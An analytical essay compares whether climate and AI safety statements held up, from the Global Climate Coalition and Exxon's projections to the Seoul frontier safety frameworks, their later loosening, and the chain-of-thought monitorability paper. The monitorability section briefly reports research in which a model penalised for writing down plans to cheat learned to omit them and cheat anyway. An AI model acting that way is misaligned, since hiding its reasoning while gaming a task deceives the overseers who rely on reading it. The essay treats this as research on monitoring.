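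The coalition's technical committee thought the IPCC's sentence about a discernible human influence on climate went "beyond what can be justified by current scientific knowledge", according to the Climate Investigations Center (2018). That was defensible in 1995, when the IPCC itself claimed only a "balance of evidence". The coalition could have publicly taken its advisers' private position that the physics was sound but that it was too early to say a human influence had been detected. An assessment body could have worked with that position, because it makes clear which observations would settle the matter.

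### The end of the coalition

BP had left the coalition by 1997. That May its chief executive, John Browne, told an audience at Stanford University that there was an effective consensus on a "discernible human influence" on the climate, using the IPCC's phrase. He said the time to consider policy was before anyone had conclusively proved the link. Shell left in 1998 and Ford at the end of 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed within a few months. The coalition closed in 2002.

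The coalition seems to have got the policy it wanted despite losing the argument about the science. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that the coalition existed to stop. According to briefing notes for a State Department official who met the coalition that June, its advice was part of the reason. The coalition said it had served its purpose.

BP kept repeating the finding but acted on it less consistently. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced this to 25% in 2023, after energy prices had soared, and in 2025 it dropped the target and planned to raise output. It did not need to dispute the science to make these changes. Because a company can endorse a finding about harm and later change its response, an endorsement procedure should record both the finding and what the company intends to do about it.

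### What Exxon's scientists projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes measured how much the company had known by comparing every warming projection they could find in its internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, which is close to what happened. The company's scientists correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

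Exxon's own experts broadly agreed with the IPCC, but its executives spoke as though the question were unsettled. In October 1997 its chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled the public. Its scientists had published many of their results in ordinary journals, so the company was not hiding a discovery.

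This suggests that a body collecting endorsements should ask each company whether its internal estimates match its public position. Outside evaluators can sometimes check the answer, as METR did when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. For ExxonMobil, the comparison between internal estimates and public position came decades too late to affect the relevant policies.

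ExxonMobil later accepted the IPCC's main findings and supported the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. By November 2024 the oil company's support was firmer than the US government's, and its chief executive, Darren Woods, urged the incoming Trump administration not to leave the agreement.

### The United States leaves the climate bodies

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Each reversal followed a change of president. The evidence for climate change grew stronger throughout, but in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job" ever.

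On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement is based. The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026), a formal notice to the treaty's members. Until then the United States remains a member but does not take part. It sent no official delegation to the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, for the second year in a row. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that visiting American politicians, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections, promised that the country would return "with humility".

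The Democrats who attended COP31 cannot return the United States to the Paris Agreement themselves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that one of them, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, expected this to require a Democratic administration in 2029. By then the country would first have to rejoin the UN climate convention. The Senate approved that treaty by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on the 1992 vote or would need a new one.

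Returning to the IPCC would be much simpler, because it has no procedure for leaving. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains that any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government that wants to withdraw stops attending, nominating authors and paying. The United States, which has historically provided about 30% of the panel's voluntary contributions (roughly $67 million), missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in early 2025. But 55 authors from American institutions, nominated through other channels, are still working on the next set of reports, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel.

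The panel met again in Bangkok in March 2026, without the United States and with a budget shortfall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026). The assessment has continued without its largest funder, but it has lost that country's endorsement. A body that admits experts by several routes and receives money from many governments can keep working while a member is away. The International AI Safety Report showed some of this resilience when it went ahead without American support.

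### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it.

All three have continued to say similar things, which is the easiest test of whether the statement holds. It is hard to tell whether they have acted on it, because it doesn't specify any action. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* points out that each of their companies has published a plan for monitoring dangerous capabilities. But in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, no company got more than a D+ for its handling of existential risk. The institute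 campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades are its reviewers' opinions, though the reviewers include critics and academics who know the field in detail.

The 2023 statement is compatible with each of the positions Altman has taken on regulation. Two weeks before signing it, he proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. In May 2025, under a new administration and while OpenAI was raising very large sums, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for regulation and independent testing before release.

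Government support for shared statements has also shifted. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom would not sign even a loosely worded declaration. Britain had elected a new government since Bletchley, though it still backs the International AI Safety Report.

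### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were much more specific. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. Each was to publish a framework before the Paris summit, setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" and what the company would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep risks below its thresholds.

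METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who published.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Most of the companies that did not publish were some way behind the leaders, so the count looks worse than it is. It is more troubling that at least five of the twelve companies that did publish have since loosened their promises. Those five are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) treat as the leaders in capability in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Researchers watch these companies more closely than the rest, so others may have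 loosened their promises unnoticed.

Some of the changes are small but make commitments looser or harder to check. In February 2025 xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August this had become "may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had defined one danger threshold partly as AI progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, but the next version mentions only "historical rates". METR has since estimated a broadly similar quantity at Anthropic, so an outsider might have been able to check the old threshold, whereas almost nobody could check the new one. Google also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public wording without changing its practice,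 but neither company explained these edits.

Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at length. Its first policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would achieve little while less careful developers carried on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds merit in the change, because being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. But it also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had already undermined frameworks across the industry.

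Anthropic gave up its trigger for a pause and, in exchange, promised regular risk reports and more outside review. Those promises led to METR's criticism of the August 2026 report. The added scrutiny helps anyone writing an assessment, but it is a poor substitute for the pause if reviewers find something alarming.

The Midas Project has also accused OpenAI of breaking a framework that was still in force. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI's rules required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company did not meet this requirement. OpenAI maintained that it had complied and said the wording was ambiguous. Both could be partly right, since a company that writes its own rules loosely can usually interpret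 them in a way that fits what it did.

Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments gives a rough idea of whether shared statements will hold. Sixteen companies made such commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct and found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. The forum's advice may have helped its members comply, but their higher scores may also reflect that they are large, closely watched companies that signed early. The Biden administration had left office by the time the scores were published.

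### Keeping models' reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by more than 40 researchers, argues that developers should try to keep a model's chain of thought readable to people. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that it plans to cheat or deceive, often before it does so. Tomek Korbak of the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

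The paper called this opportunity "fragile" because ordinary commercial decisions could end it. Developers might train models so heavily for correct answers that the reasoning drifts into shorthand that people can't follow, or adopt designs in which a model reasons in numbers rather than words. They might also train the reasoning to look harmless. OpenAI researchers had shown earlier in 2025 that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat could learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. The paper recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning was, publish the results and consider them when making design choices.

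The request has held up fairly well so far. OpenAI published a set of tests for readability in December 2025, and METR has since used models' reasoning in its risk report and in its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubt that monitoring models' reasoning is enough, because "detection is not prevention".

However, the companies have had little reason to go against the request. Readable reasoning helps their own engineers find faults, and preserving it gives rivals no advantage. The request will face a serious test if someone builds a much cheaper or more capable model whose reasoning can't be read. The paper set no threshold at which a developer should reject such a design, and its authors signed as researchers, so their signatures don't commit their employers.

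### What the companies gain by warning

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and said the government should regulate them. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, asked what the companies stood to gain.

The experts and former officials it interviewed suggested several answers. Both companies were preparing to go public and needed capital, so it helped to look like the industry's cautious leaders. With congressional elections weeks away, speaking first could also let them influence the rules before anyone else wrote them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as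 fearmongering, and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX".

Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Anthropic's answer is that it has been consistent, and its warnings do long predate its plans to sell shares. But those plans could still affect which rules it asks for. OpenAI's answer is stronger in principle, because a pause, unlike a warning, costs money. To judge how much it cost, outsiders would need to know which training runs stopped, for how long, and who decided that they could resume. A pause that lets a competitor get ahead would be much better evidence that a company believes its warnings than a pause to fix a fault, which is ordinary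 prudence.

A company's motives don't show whether its warnings are accurate. DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes, yet it was right about CFCs. A company exaggerating a danger to impress investors may publish the same sentence as one describing it honestly. Assessors can ask for the evidence behind the warning and compare what a company tells the public with what it tells investors. American law requires a company selling shares to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and the company can be liable for misleading statements there. Lawyers tend to fill these documents with every conceivable risk, so the specific claims about safeguards are more useful to compare.

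### Why some statements held better than others

| Statement | Cost of keeping to it | Specificity | Outside checks | Trigger for action | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC finding, 1995 | Low to repeat, high to act on | Precise about evidence, silent on policy | Later measurements and IPCC reports | None | Later reports strengthened it, but the US government has disowned it |
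| Extinction statement, 2023 | Almost none | One sentence with no duties | None | None | The three company heads still say similar things |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | High if a model crosses a threshold | Clear duties, but companies set the thresholds | Nonprofit trackers, and later some laws | Yes, as each company defines it | 12 of 20 published, and at least five loosened |
| Readable reasoning, 2025 | Low so far | Names one property to preserve | Evaluators with access to the reasoning | None | Mostly kept |
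| Company warnings, September 2026 | Depends on any pause | General calls for rules and testing | Evaluators inside both companies, from autumn 2026 | Not agreed | Too early to tell |

The burden each statement placed on its signatories explains most of this pattern. They kept the statements that required little of them and loosened those that required a lot, usually when competition increased the burden. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of burden from that of specificity, because the specific promises were also the burdensome ones. Outsiders can tell that a company has broken a promise only if the promise is specific, so the extinction statement has no known breaches partly because it is vague.

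Outside checks did not stop companies from loosening their frameworks, but they made the changes visible. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, and anyone can compare them. An assessment body could, with little effort, keep a similar list for every company that endorses its findings, and ask for a reason whenever a promise gets weaker. A good promise to ask for next would be to let outside evaluators publish without interference, which none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included.

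A trigger helps only if someone other than the signatory decides when it has been met. Most of the Seoul frameworks, like DuPont's 1975 promise, have no such independent judge. The calls for a pause that several companies made in the first half of 2026 were even weaker. The Future of Life Institute notes that they depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to tie limits to perplexity at least offered a possible trigger.

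### Whether vague statements lead to firmer ones

A sceptic would say that vague statements last because they bind nobody. A company gets credit for concern, a government gets a successful summit, and neither has to change its plans. Such statements could do harm if they persuade the public that somebody is dealing with the problem.

Diplomats usually take the more favorable view that agreeing on something general makes it easier to agree on something specific later. The ozone treaties support this. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs, which they agreed to two years later in Montreal. For AI, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Bletchley summit as the start of a step-by-step process that produced the Seoul commitments six months later. Those commitments drew on frameworks that three companies had already written,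 and California and the EU have since written the idea into law.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's review of its own policy found a mixed record. The voluntary policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and had influenced laws in California and New York, but it had not produced agreement about how dangerous any particular model was.

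Making promises legally binding can also weaken them. If a large developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects to be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to write a vaguer one. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying the minimum that frameworks must contain, as the EU's code of practice does for companies that sign it.

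The diplomats' view seems right when the vague statement comes with a date for the next step. The governments that adopted the Vienna Convention also asked for talks on a CFC protocol, to finish by 1987 if possible. The Seoul signatories also had a deadline, the Paris summit, and twelve of them eventually produced frameworks. But they set no later date for checking whether the frameworks had become stronger or weaker, and the leading companies then weakened theirs. The extinction statement had no next step. If a company will endorse only a general sentence about AI risk, the assessment body should probably accept it and tell the company when it will come back with a more specific one.
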